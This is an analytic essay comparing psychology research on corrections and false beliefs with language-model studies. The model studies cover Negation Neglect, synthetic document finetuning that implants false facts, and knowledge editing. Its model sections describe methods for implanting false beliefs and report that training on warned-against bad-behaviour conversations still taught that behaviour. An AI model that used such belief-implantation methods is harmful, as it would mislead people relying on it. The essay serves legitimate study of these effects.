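Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the invented words had produced the result. (Their article has the same title, *Believe It or Not*, as Slocum and colleagues' paper on language models.) Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor has learned almost nothing about twyrins, so they can store little except the original sentence and a tag marking it false. But someone who learns that "this person is a liberal" is false can instead store that the person is conservative.

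In one experiment, 20 students saw photographs of people with true or false statements about them. Interrupting the students made them remember false statements as true only when knowing that a statement was false told them little about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) describes later work by Richter and colleagues, who found the effect for claims that people knew little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulfur", but not for claims that they could easily check against what they knew, such as "soft soap is edible".

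Hasson and colleagues also tested how people treat a statement before they know whether it is true. After reading "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", students had to decide quickly whether the letters "optimist" formed a word. People do this faster when they already have the idea in mind. The average time for such words was 626 milliseconds when the statement was true, 721 when it was false and 698 when the students did not know yet. On the Spinozan hypothesis, the students should have treated an unverified statement like a true one. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the label "true" makes people pay more attention to a statement, and there were only 16 students. Still, one would expect this result if people can read a statement and wait to judge whether it is true.

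Nadarevic and Erdfelder raised the more basic objection that counting correct answers mixes real memories with guesses. A person who has forgotten whether a sentence was true has to guess, and "true" is a natural guess in most situations. The researchers repeated the interruption experiment with 65 people and trivia statements, and then with 86 people and Gilbert's invented words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which for Nadarevic and Erdfelder includes only statements that people recognised.

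| Experiment | True, no distraction | True, distraction | False, no distraction | False, distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues, invented words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Gilbert and colleagues, smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Nadarevic and Erdfelder, trivia | 85% | 77% | 89% | 77% |
| Nadarevic and Erdfelder, invented words | 54% | 54% | 46% | 36% |

With trivia, distraction harmed memory for both labels. With invented words, the scores followed Gilbert's pattern, so Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Suppose that someone recognises a statement. With probability *d* they also remember its label. Otherwise they guess, and pick the right label with probability *a*. The chance of a correct answer is then

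*d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*

For false statements, the estimates of *d* and *a* were 0.23 and 0.33 without distraction, which gives about 0.48, and 0.19 and 0.26 with distraction, which gives about 0.40. Most of the drop came from people guessing "false" less often, and the small change in memory could have been due to chance. For true statements, distraction reduced memory from 0.42 to 0.25, but people also guessed "true" more often, which hid most of the loss. So the only clear effect on memory was for "true" labels, the opposite of what the Spinozan hypothesis predicts.

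Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether guessing could explain their results. When students wrongly thought they had seen a sentence before, they called it false more often than true. Students also took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences, although they might have if they were unsure. But the unseen sentences had not been interrupted, so the answers about them don't show how people guess about sentences they half remember. In both of Nadarevic and Erdfelder's experiments, the distracted group was more inclined to guess "true". Street and Kingstone found that distraction increased "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure".

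Nadarevic and Erdfelder conclude that people can store either label and tend to store whichever is useful. Someone learning vocabulary mainly needs to know which translations are right, whereas someone preparing for a quiz can also use knowing which answers are wrong. However, Nadarevic and Bell found no sign that people pay more attention to the unexpected label in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (2024). In their preregistered experiment, 208 people read invented advertising claims with "true" or "false" badges. They remembered both labels equally well, whether most of the claims were labelled true or most were labelled false.

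### The defenders' reply

Mandelbaum's *Thinking is Believing* defends the strong version of the hypothesis, that people cannot consider any proposition without believing it. In the chapter *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum say that critics who attribute the results to guessing usually rely on experiments without distraction. Distraction is essential to the theory because it is supposed to stop people from rejecting a claim but not from accepting it. This is a fair objection to the advertising study, but not to Nadarevic and Erdfelder's two experiments, which did distract people.

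Porot and Mandelbaum also cite a skin-conductance study, still under review when they wrote, in which remembering a false sentence as true seemed to produce a different bodily response from remembering a true one as false. That would be hard to explain if both mistakes were guesses. Their other evidence includes a finding by Brashier and colleagues that fact-check labels work better after a headline than alongside it. They argue that a startling headline takes up attention that people need to reject it. But someone who stores both kinds of label would also need attention to store them, so the finding does not favour either theory.

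*Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* reports brain scans of 70 people playing a game about where a dog was hiding. The scans showed extra brain activity when people thought about a location without believing the dog was there, which fits the idea that withholding belief takes additional work. This does not show that people believed the thought first, because keeping a possibility separate from one's beliefs could take effort even if one never believed it.

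The strong hypothesis looks doubtful, since people seem able to suspend judgement and to remember that something is false when they have a use for the information. There is better support for the weaker claim that people who are distracted while reading false statements often treat them as true later, especially when they know little about the subject. Porot and Mandelbaum say that a habit of guessing "true" would hardly be better than gullibility. That may be right in practice, but if people guess when asked, their wrong answers need not come from beliefs they formed while reading.

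### How losing a tag could restore a belief

The idea of a tag could also explain belief regression. A person may remember a claim after forgetting the details that came with it, including that it was false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe how someone could then recall the claim without its "false" tag and accept it by mistake. They also cite evidence that older adults regress more than younger ones, which fits this account because older adults are particularly bad at recalling such details.

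The two theories predict different results when a tag is lost. On the Spinozan theory, a false claim without its tag looks like a true one, so the person believes it again without any new evidence. On the Cartesian theory, the person no longer knows whether the claim is true. They might still believe it again, but only because it sounds plausible or fits their other opinions.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results do not settle which is right. People who wrongly remembered the researchers confirming a false claim may have lost the claim's "false" tag, or they may have been guessing from what they now believed. But what people had learned about true claims also faded. A theory in which only false claims are tagged does not explain this by itself, because true claims would have no tag to lose.

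### Training a language model on documents with warnings

With language models, researchers can control exactly what a warning looks like and how often it appears. Slocum and colleagues noticed that a disclaimer at the start of synthetic documents did not stop a model from believing the claim they contained. In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues published much more extensive tests of this effect, which they call Negation Neglect.

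The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences to the beginning and end of every document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stronger version, they also put a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

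The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents about each claim. They then asked 50 questions per claim, including some designed to catch a model that was only repeating a phrase. On average, the models treated the claims as true in 2.5% of cases before training and 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings. After training on the same documents without warnings, the figure was 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference. The stronger version gave similar results, and the effect also appeared in other models, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

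When the model instead had the documents with warnings in its prompt, it treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time. So the model could generally interpret the warnings when it read them, but training on the documents still led it to treat the false claims as true.

Mayne and colleagues also tried marking documents as fiction or giving the claim a 3% chance of being true, but a smaller Qwen model still learned the claims as facts. Its belief rate rose from 12.0% to over 97% with every alternative label. Models do treat Harry Potter as fictional, but their training data includes many documents that discuss the books and films as fiction, which provide much more information than a label on a story.

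When the documents also gave the correct information, such as that Noah Lyles had won the race, the average belief rate fell to 39.9%. It remained highest for the most plausible claims. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. When the researchers wrote new documents this way for two of the claims, the belief rates were 0% and 7%.

The 7% belief rate came from documents denying that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, was a dentist. The model said he was not a dentist when asked an open question, but it often chose "dentist" to fill in a blank in a sentence about him. Mayne and colleagues think training had linked his name to the profession even though the model had learned the denial. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

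They found a similar problem with behaviour. They trained another Qwen model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond like this. The model learned the bad behaviour about as much as when trained without the warnings, although this did not happen with every model they tried.

### Why training favours the false claim

Even when a document opens with a warning, the model must still learn to predict the sentences below it, which describe Sheeran winning. Treating the win as a fact helps the model predict them, but so would learning that there is a false story in which Sheeran wins. Mayne and colleagues argue that models have an *inductive bias* towards treating the win as a fact, meaning that training tends to produce this solution even when another would fit the data equally well.

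They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained a model on documents full of warnings that the claim was false, together with 150 questions about the claim and answers that did not endorse it. The model learned to deny the eruption. Its prediction error on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same error as a model trained without the questions. In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, and the model soon began to treat the eruption as real.

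This is good evidence that the model did not have to adopt the claim to predict the documents, since it had already learned to predict them while denying it. The belief did not return by itself either, because the model was still training on vivid accounts of the eruption. The experiment doesn't explain where the bias comes from. Mayne suspects that models have been trained on too few documents of this kind to learn how a label should affect what they take from the text. A small attempt to teach them this had mixed or negative results.

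It is also unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers did some rough checks with retracted scientific papers, which often keep their original text with a retraction notice added. In some cases, a model gave a paper's discredited conclusion when asked about the subject, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. But the model may have been trained on a copy from before the retraction, or on other articles that repeated the findings.

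### How similar are people and models?

Both people and models can learn a claim while the warning that it is false has little effect on their later answers. But people made this mistake mainly when something distracted them, and even then they called only about a third of Gilbert's false sentences true. The models had no distracting task, yet they adopted most of the claims despite warnings around every relevant sentence.

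The Spinozan hypothesis is also about understanding, but models don't seem to fail at understanding. A model usually rejects the claim when the documents are in its prompt, and the failure appears when training changes the weights. In people, understanding is hard to separate from memory, because someone who reads a sentence normally understands it and forms a memory of it at the same time. Gilbert's theory attributes the problem to a second step, rejecting the claim, that people don't always complete. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to the kind of solution that training tends to produce, which a model can reach without first believing the claim and then failing to reject it.

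We also don't know that models lose the warning the way a person might lose a tag marking a claim as false. The retracted papers suggest that a model can sometimes retain both the conclusion and the retraction without using the retraction to check the conclusion. Such a model would be more like Schwitzgebel's driver Ben, who remembers the email about the bridge if asked, than like someone who has forgotten reading it.

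People and models may be most alike in what helps them avoid believing a false claim. Hasson and colleagues found that people were better at remembering that a claim was false when its falsity gave them something else to believe, and models adopted fewer false claims when the documents included the right answer. Gilbert's experiments always presented the verdict separately from the claim, which is the arrangement that works badly for models. None of these studies compared "A twyrin is not a doctor" with "A twyrin is a doctor" followed by the word "false", so it is unclear whether putting the denial inside the sentence would help distracted people as much as it helps models.

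## Asking about the consequences of a belief

Most of the experiments on people so far asked directly about the corrected claim. Someone who has just read a correction knows which claim the researchers care about and can repeat the correction. To answer a question about what follows from the claim, they have to reason from what they believe. Schwitzgebel's driver Ben, for example, will say the bridge is closed if a friend asks whether it's open, but if she asks when he needs to leave for work, he may give the time that suited the old route.

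A wrong answer of this kind doesn't prove that the old belief has survived. Ben might be sure that the bridge is closed but never have worked out how long the detour takes. People who never held the false belief can also guess the same answer. So these experiments compare people who read a correction with people who never saw the false claim, or with people who read the claim without a correction.

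### The warehouse fire

In 1988 the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. People first read that a closet contained cans of paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. They still used the paint and gas to explain the fire more often than people who had never read about them, as Johnson and Seifert (1992) recount in *Memory and Discredited Information*. This tendency to keep using information in later reasoning after receiving a retraction is called the *continued influence effect*.

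Johnson and Seifert ran their own version with 64 students at the University of Michigan. Each student read 13 short messages, one to a page, without turning back. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that the closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups learned in the sixth message that the closet had been empty before the fire, and the other learned this in the twelfth. The third group, a control, read from the start that the closet was empty.

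The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Ten more asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense and why an insurer might refuse a claim. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections or contradictions.

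A coder who did not know which group each student was in counted the inference answers that fitted careless storage of paint and gas. The control group averaged 1.3 such answers. Students who received the immediate correction averaged 4.0 and those who received the delayed correction averaged 3.5, although 91% of the immediate group and all of the delayed group recalled the correction. Excluding the few students who did not recall it did not change the pattern.

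The control group's score serves as a baseline, because anyone might guess that carelessness played a part in a warehouse fire, and the coder counted mentions of carelessness too. Compared with that baseline, the retracted message accounts for about 2.7 extra answers in the immediate group and 2.2 in the delayed group.

Earlier researchers had suspected that the trouble came from conclusions people drew before the correction. A reader might decide that gas made the fire intense, then learn that there was no gas, and never revise the conclusion. But the immediate group had almost no time to draw conclusions before the correction, which came before they read about the features of the fire that paint and gas could explain. They probably used the paint and gas to explain the fire after learning that the closet was empty.

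In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested with 61 students whether people kept mentioning the paint and gas merely because the words had stuck in their minds. One group read that the materials were in a shop across the street. That group gave an average of only 1.13 answers about volatile materials, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to keep using retracted information when it explains something.

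The same experiment also asked students directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13.1% blamed the volatile materials, but 64.5% referred to them at least once as if they had really been involved. These figures are weaker evidence of a gap between the students' stated answers and their reasoning, because they combine all three groups, two of which had no correction to remember. The story also mentioned a short circuit, so a student could consistently say that bad wiring started the fire and gas cylinders caused the explosions. The better evidence is that students who received a correction recalled that the closet had been empty and still used its supposed contents to explain what happened.

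### Supplying another cause

If people keep using the paint and gas in their answers because those details explain the fire, a correction should work better when it comes with another explanation. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 more students. After the correction, one group read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

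| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone had almost no effect on the students' inferences about paint and gas. When students were also given arson as an alternative cause, these inferences fell nearly to the level seen in people who had never read about paint and gas. Better memory for the correction can't explain this, because only 75% of the students given the alternative cause recalled the correction, compared with 95% of those given the correction alone.

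The last column is less encouraging, because students with the alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the other students who had read about them. Some of those mentions came from their summaries, where they may only have been reporting what they had read. But arson also gives students a different answer to the same questions, so a student could name the rags and still consider the gas cylinders a second possibility.

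Later versions of the experiment have given less clear results. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports an online version with 78 Americans and stricter scoring. "Gas cylinders exploded" would count as using the retracted information, but a general remark about flammable things in the shop would not. This time the correction alone clearly reduced references to paint and gas. The results could not show whether giving an alternative cause reduced them further.

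In two further experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers, the control group never read the original claim but did read the correction, which mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas. This group mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers took this as a sign that the correction itself could give people the idea. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, object that the result could equally mean that the correction had removed all of the claim's influence. In their own study of 44 French speakers, the control group never read about paint and gas. People answered each inference question by dividing ten points among four possible answers, and those who had read the retracted claim again favoured the answers that fitted it.

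The effect is harder to find in some other settings. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), participants read 27 statements about a man called John. For some participants, these included a retracted claim that he had slept with his best friend's wife. Three such experiments gave mixed evidence that retracted claims still affected people's impressions of John. A list of facts about a person may still make sense without any one of them, whereas the fire story needs a cause.

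### Failing to update the story or failing to recall the correction

Psychologists have two main explanations of the continued influence effect, and both could be true. In the *model-updating* account, a reader builds a mental model of an event by combining the report with their own inferences, attitudes and feelings. In the warehouse story, a short circuit sets off paint and gas, which produce explosions and toxic fumes. The retraction removes the paint and gas, leaving the explosions without a cause. Readers may keep the gas in their model because the story makes no sense without it, or they may remember the retraction without revising the rest of the story to fit it.

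On the *retrieval-failure* account, people keep both the claim and the retraction in memory. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling that the closet was empty takes effort. People can therefore fail to recall the correction when answering that question, even if they remember it when a researcher asks about it directly, because only the direct question prompts them to look for it.

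The accounts imply different things about belief. If model updating fails, the representation that guides a person's inferences never fully changed. If retrieval fails, the old claim and the correction compete each time the person answers, and the person sometimes retrieves the old claim. Both accounts can explain why an alternative cause such as arson helps. Under model updating, arson fills the gap that the correction leaves in the person's explanation of the fire. Under the retrieval account, it gives the person something else to retrieve when asked about the explosions.

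Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, set out to measure the mental models themselves. They gave 435 people in the UK a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. A named man said a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped toxic waste there, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each man was either a professional journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Half the participants learned which each man was before reading his statement. The rest found out only after reading the statements and answering questions about the event.

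Participants answered nine questions about how they understood the situation, such as how risky the water would be to drink. They did this right after the accusation and again after the retraction. They then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*. After that, they rated their agreement with six statements consistent with the accusation, such as that the company should take responsibility.

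When people knew early on who was speaking, the continued influence was stronger if the accuser was credible and weaker if the retractor was credible. In a statistical analysis, people's answers about the situation after the retraction accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. When people learned only later who had been speaking, credibility made no difference. Hey and colleagues argue that credibility would have mattered in this case too if the problem were purely one of retrieval, because these participants also knew about the sources well before the final test.

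This supports model updating, but not decisively. The questions that measured the mental models resemble the statements that measured the continued influence effect, so it is not surprising that one predicted the other. Participants who learned about the sources late may also have forgotten, 45 minutes later, which man was the blogger. The check at the end does not rule this out, because participants saw the descriptions of both men again before rating them. Hey and colleagues also report some effects that model updating alone can't explain.

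*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (2022) gives some evidence against the model-updating account. People tend to treat a change of place as the start of a new event, so a retraction that arrives after a move should be harder to fit into an existing mental model. Experiments in real rooms and in virtual reality found no such disadvantage, though they could have missed a small one.

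### Remembering a correction without believing it

Both accounts assume that people accept the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) that tested this assumption. People read about a minibus accident and learned first that the passengers were elderly, then that they were not. Over 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, and these people used the original claim in their reasoning about as often as people who had never received a correction.

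There is nothing puzzling about these people. They thought the passengers were elderly, heard someone deny it, and were not convinced. A researcher who asks only whether they remember the correction would wrongly count them as people who know the truth but still reason from a falsehood. Of the four combinations described at the start, they belong with the reader who distrusts a correction, not with Ben.

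It is unclear how much of the warehouse result this explains, because Johnson and Seifert asked students whether they had noticed the correction, not whether they believed it. The students had no strong reason to doubt a police investigator, but they might have wondered how an empty closet could produce explosions and toxic fumes. That would also help explain why a second cause made the correction easier to accept. However, disbelief is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a person can accept a retraction and still forget to apply it to a question that doesn't mention it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to ask people whether they believe the correction and whether they remember it.

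### Reminding people of the false claim

The evidence now favours repeating a false claim when correcting it. Some researchers used to worry that repetition would make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable, but on the model-updating account it might help people notice the contradiction and revise the story. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), which also tracked readers' eye movements, people relied less on retracted information when the text explicitly reminded them of the original claim. They also remembered the original cause, the alternative cause and the retraction better. These reminders repeated the false claim, unlike the accuracy reminders used by Chae and colleagues.

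The order of the parts seems to matter less. Some fact-checkers put the myth before the facts, others start with the facts, and a few leave out the myth. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared these formats in four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on human-caused climate change, followed by a correction in one of the three formats. The accuracy of their climate beliefs averaged 3.54 out of 5 with the myth first, 3.64 with the facts first and 3.50 with the facts alone. These differences could easily be due to chance.

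Answers to one question did depend on the format. People who saw the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the other groups estimated 88% or 89%. The figure in the corrections was 97%. But across the four experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that format made little difference as long as the correction contained the important information.

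Warning people before they read anything can also help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), researchers explained the continued influence effect to participants in advance. These participants relied less on the retracted information but still used some of it, so carelessness probably isn't the only cause of the effect.

### Ripple effects in language models

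Researchers who edit a language model face a version of the same problem. Adding a new fact to a model should also change many of its other answers, and these further changes are called *ripple effects*. Suppose an edit changes the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

| Question | Before the edit | After a consistent edit |
|---|---|---|
| What temperature do cakes usually bake at? | 350°F | 450°F |
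| What is that in Celsius? | About 177°C | About 232°C |
| Can I bake a cake in a mould that is safe up to 400°F? | Yes | No |
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 212°F | 212°F |
| How long does a cake take to bake? | The usual time | The edit leaves this open |

To answer the question about the mould, the model has to combine the edited fact with other information. If it still says yes, the edit may have changed little more than the reply to one question. Or the model may have failed to compare the two temperatures, as a person might. Researchers can test for the second possibility by checking whether the unedited model draws the same kind of conclusion from facts it learned in ordinary training.

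In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" and built a set of test questions called RippleEdits. They found that the leading editing methods of the time often left a model's other answers inconsistent with the new fact. RippleEdits covers only a small share of the possible consequences, mostly close to the edited fact, and tests one edit at a time. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

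One sentence also rarely determines what should follow from it. Real gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter. If gravity followed an inverse cube law instead, the force would fall to an eighth. The Earth might then take a different time to go round the Sun, or something else might keep the year the same length. A model that has learned only the new law has no basis for choosing the answer the researchers want.

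### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues addressed this by including supporting reasons and likely consequences in the background story for each false fact. They sorted their 24 false facts into four classes by how much they conflict with a model's existing knowledge.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
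| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For each fact, the researchers compared the unaltered model with three others: one given the most convincing of the 20 system prompts, one edited with AlphaEdit, and one trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They normally implanted one fact at a time, so a clash between two implanted facts could not cause a failure.

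For SDF, a language model proposed types of document, generated ideas for documents of each type, and then wrote and revised the documents. Training used LoRA, which learns a compact set of changes to a model's weights instead of adjusting every weight separately. The false fact spread less far into the model's other answers when the training documents were paraphrases of the background story than when they were more varied.

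Three tests measured how widely each model used its false fact. In the *downstream tasks*, the model did a practical job that the fact affected, such as writing software for a smart oven or making a web page with a cake recipe. Questions about *causal implications* covered a direct consequence of the fact without mentioning it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery should have for hot equipment. *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations made without looking up the answer. In one, the model estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that treats 450°F as normal should give a higher estimate.

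Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better. Both the prompted and the SDF models used most of the false facts in all three tests, though they did worse on the egregious facts in the practical tasks. SDF sometimes also affected answers to questions only distantly related to the original claim. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

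The models edited with AlphaEdit did badly. They often picked up one aspect or consequence of a false fact without forming a consistent picture around it. The researchers had also given AlphaEdit the background story, one sentence at a time, so the models weren't simply missing information, the way Johnson and Seifert's students were missing another cause for the explosions. Perhaps a model learns how statements fit together from thousands of varied documents but not from separate edits to individual statements.

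Success on facts from after the knowledge cutoff is hard to interpret. The researchers mostly picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that the event hadn't happened. The unaltered model had no information about the event and already tended to favour the false version. The researchers also left out responses that did not clearly favour either version. The scores therefore compare the false fact with the true one only among responses where one of them made a visible difference, and do not show how often the false fact had no effect.

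The prompted models did well on questions about consequences, although they often went back to the true facts when challenged. These questions can expose a model that only repeats a sentence, but a model can pass them by following instructions to treat something as true, just as a person could by playing a part well.

### Facts that do not change behaviour

Another study had less success with SDF. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Afterwards, the models expressed different attitudes on directly related questions, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on downstream tasks did not change.

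The researchers also trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The training affected the models' opinions less as the questions moved further from the training topics, but this time it also changed their behaviour in a task that tested for gender bias. The researchers conclude that stated preferences affect a model's actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts do.

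Slocum and colleagues found that SDF did affect practical tasks, but their tasks probably required something different. A model that writes oven software has to choose a temperature, and the implanted fact supplies one. Facts about factory farming don't determine what a model should do in the same way. Someone can learn that hens suffer in battery cages and still give out an omelette recipe, because they don't mind very much or because the person who wanted the recipe didn't ask for an opinion about hens. To act differently because of a fact, a person or model also needs a value that the fact bears on and a reason to think that it matters in that situation. A model may learn some of this directly from conversations that express opinions.

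The size of the change may matter too. A new baking temperature replaces one definite answer with another, which a judge can easily spot in a recipe. A model has probably already been trained on plenty of material for and against factory farming, so more documents may only change which points it mentions more often. Slocum and colleagues' background stories also described likely consequences of each false fact. Some of their documents may therefore have discussed topics close to the test questions, though the practical tasks looked very different from anything in the documents.

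These explanations are guesses until someone tests both kinds of claim in the same model. One way would be to implant a fact about farming, such as a false figure for how much space the law requires for hens, then ask the model to design a legal henhouse and plan a school canteen menu. The henhouse design needs only the figure, while the menu would change only if the model also gave weight to the hens' welfare. If SDF changed the henhouse but not the menu, the model would have taken in the fact but lacked a reason to change the menu. If SDF changed neither, the new answers about farming would look much more like something the model had merely learned to say.

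## Testing answers with payment, social pressure and argument

People can give an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, such as to support their party, fit in with a group or get out of an argument. Researchers can change these reasons without giving new information about the claim, for example by paying for correct answers or letting people reply in private. If the answer then changes, it probably did not depend on belief alone. If it stays the same, the person may believe it, or the change may have been too small to affect the answer.

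Arguing with someone is a less clean test, because a good argument also gives them a reason to change the belief.

### Paying people for correct answers

Supporters of the US president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do, even when the question has a factual answer. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a survey that year, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. The two groups may have believed different things, or some Democrats may just not have wanted to give Reagan credit.

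In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried to find out by giving people a reason to be accurate. In 2004 and 2008, they asked American adults about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. In 2004, some people could earn $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group could earn $2 per correct answer, another read an appeal saying that accurate answers were important to the research, and a control group got neither.

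A wrong answer could flatter the person's own party or make it look bad. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president in both years, so understating economic problems usually flattered Republicans and overstating them usually flattered Democrats. The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were flattering errors minus the percentage that were unflattering errors. Across both years, the control groups made flattering errors in 39.6% of answers and unflattering errors in 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias by almost half, to 6.1 points.

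The 2008 results show what changed. They leave out people whose questions mentioned President Bush by name.

| Answers in 2008 | No incentive | Payment | Appeal for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering errors | 38.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| Unflattering errors | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Partisan bias, in points | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Both incentives removed over 60% of the bias, but the exact shares are uncertain because each group had only 200 to 250 people. The appeal worked about as well as the money, but it hardly increased the number of correct answers. People made fewer errors that favored their party and more that did not. If they had been hiding the right answer out of loyalty, more of them would likely have given it when asked to be accurate. Many probably didn't know the right answer and guessed differently once accuracy seemed important.

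Prior and colleagues allow for two possibilities. A partisan may know an inconvenient fact and choose not to report it, so the stated answer differs from the belief. Or the person may have no settled belief about the number until someone asks. For example, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president, and a request for accuracy may make them trust this shortcut less.

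How much a payment changes someone's answer should also depend on how sure they are. Suppose a Democrat has to say whether unemployment has fallen or risen. They think it has fallen, with probability *p*, but would enjoy saying that it has risen. With $2 for a correct answer, saying "fallen" instead of "risen" increases their expected payment by

$2 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = $2 × (2*p* − 1)

Honesty is worth $1.80 if *p* is 0.95 but 20 cents if *p* is 0.55, which may be less than the pleasure of criticising a Republican president. This fits another result from the study. Without an incentive, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers. Payment and appeals removed that pattern but made no difference among people who knew little.

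Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers, which removed more than half of the gap between the parties. The gap shrank further when they paid people for saying they didn't know. This again suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people who are unsure.

The typical effect may be smaller. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises the political scientist Matthew Graham's review of two decades of this research. The estimate in the title covers several methods, some of which are probably weaker than payment.

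### Guessing what the researcher thinks

Payment works best when everyone accepts the same source for the right answer. Suppose someone believes that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and a university researcher offers $2 for the correct answer. They may expect the researcher to count "no fraud" as correct and give that answer for the money. Payment would then make them hide a real belief, much as fear made the Muscovite in 1937 praise Stalin's purges.

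Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on whether Trump would be president on a future date. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump and his allies predicted that evidence of fraud would allow him to stay in office, and in 2021 they predicted that it would return him to the presidency. Participants didn't have to trust the researchers about what had happened in the election, because everyone would be able to see whether Trump was president on that date.

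The bets suggested that about 80% of the Republicans who predicted in November 2020 that Trump would overturn the result were sincere. In July 2021, the figure was over 90% for those who predicted his reinstatement. These bets are better evidence about the predictions than about the belief in fraud, because a person could be convinced that the election was stolen and still not expect a court to do anything about it.

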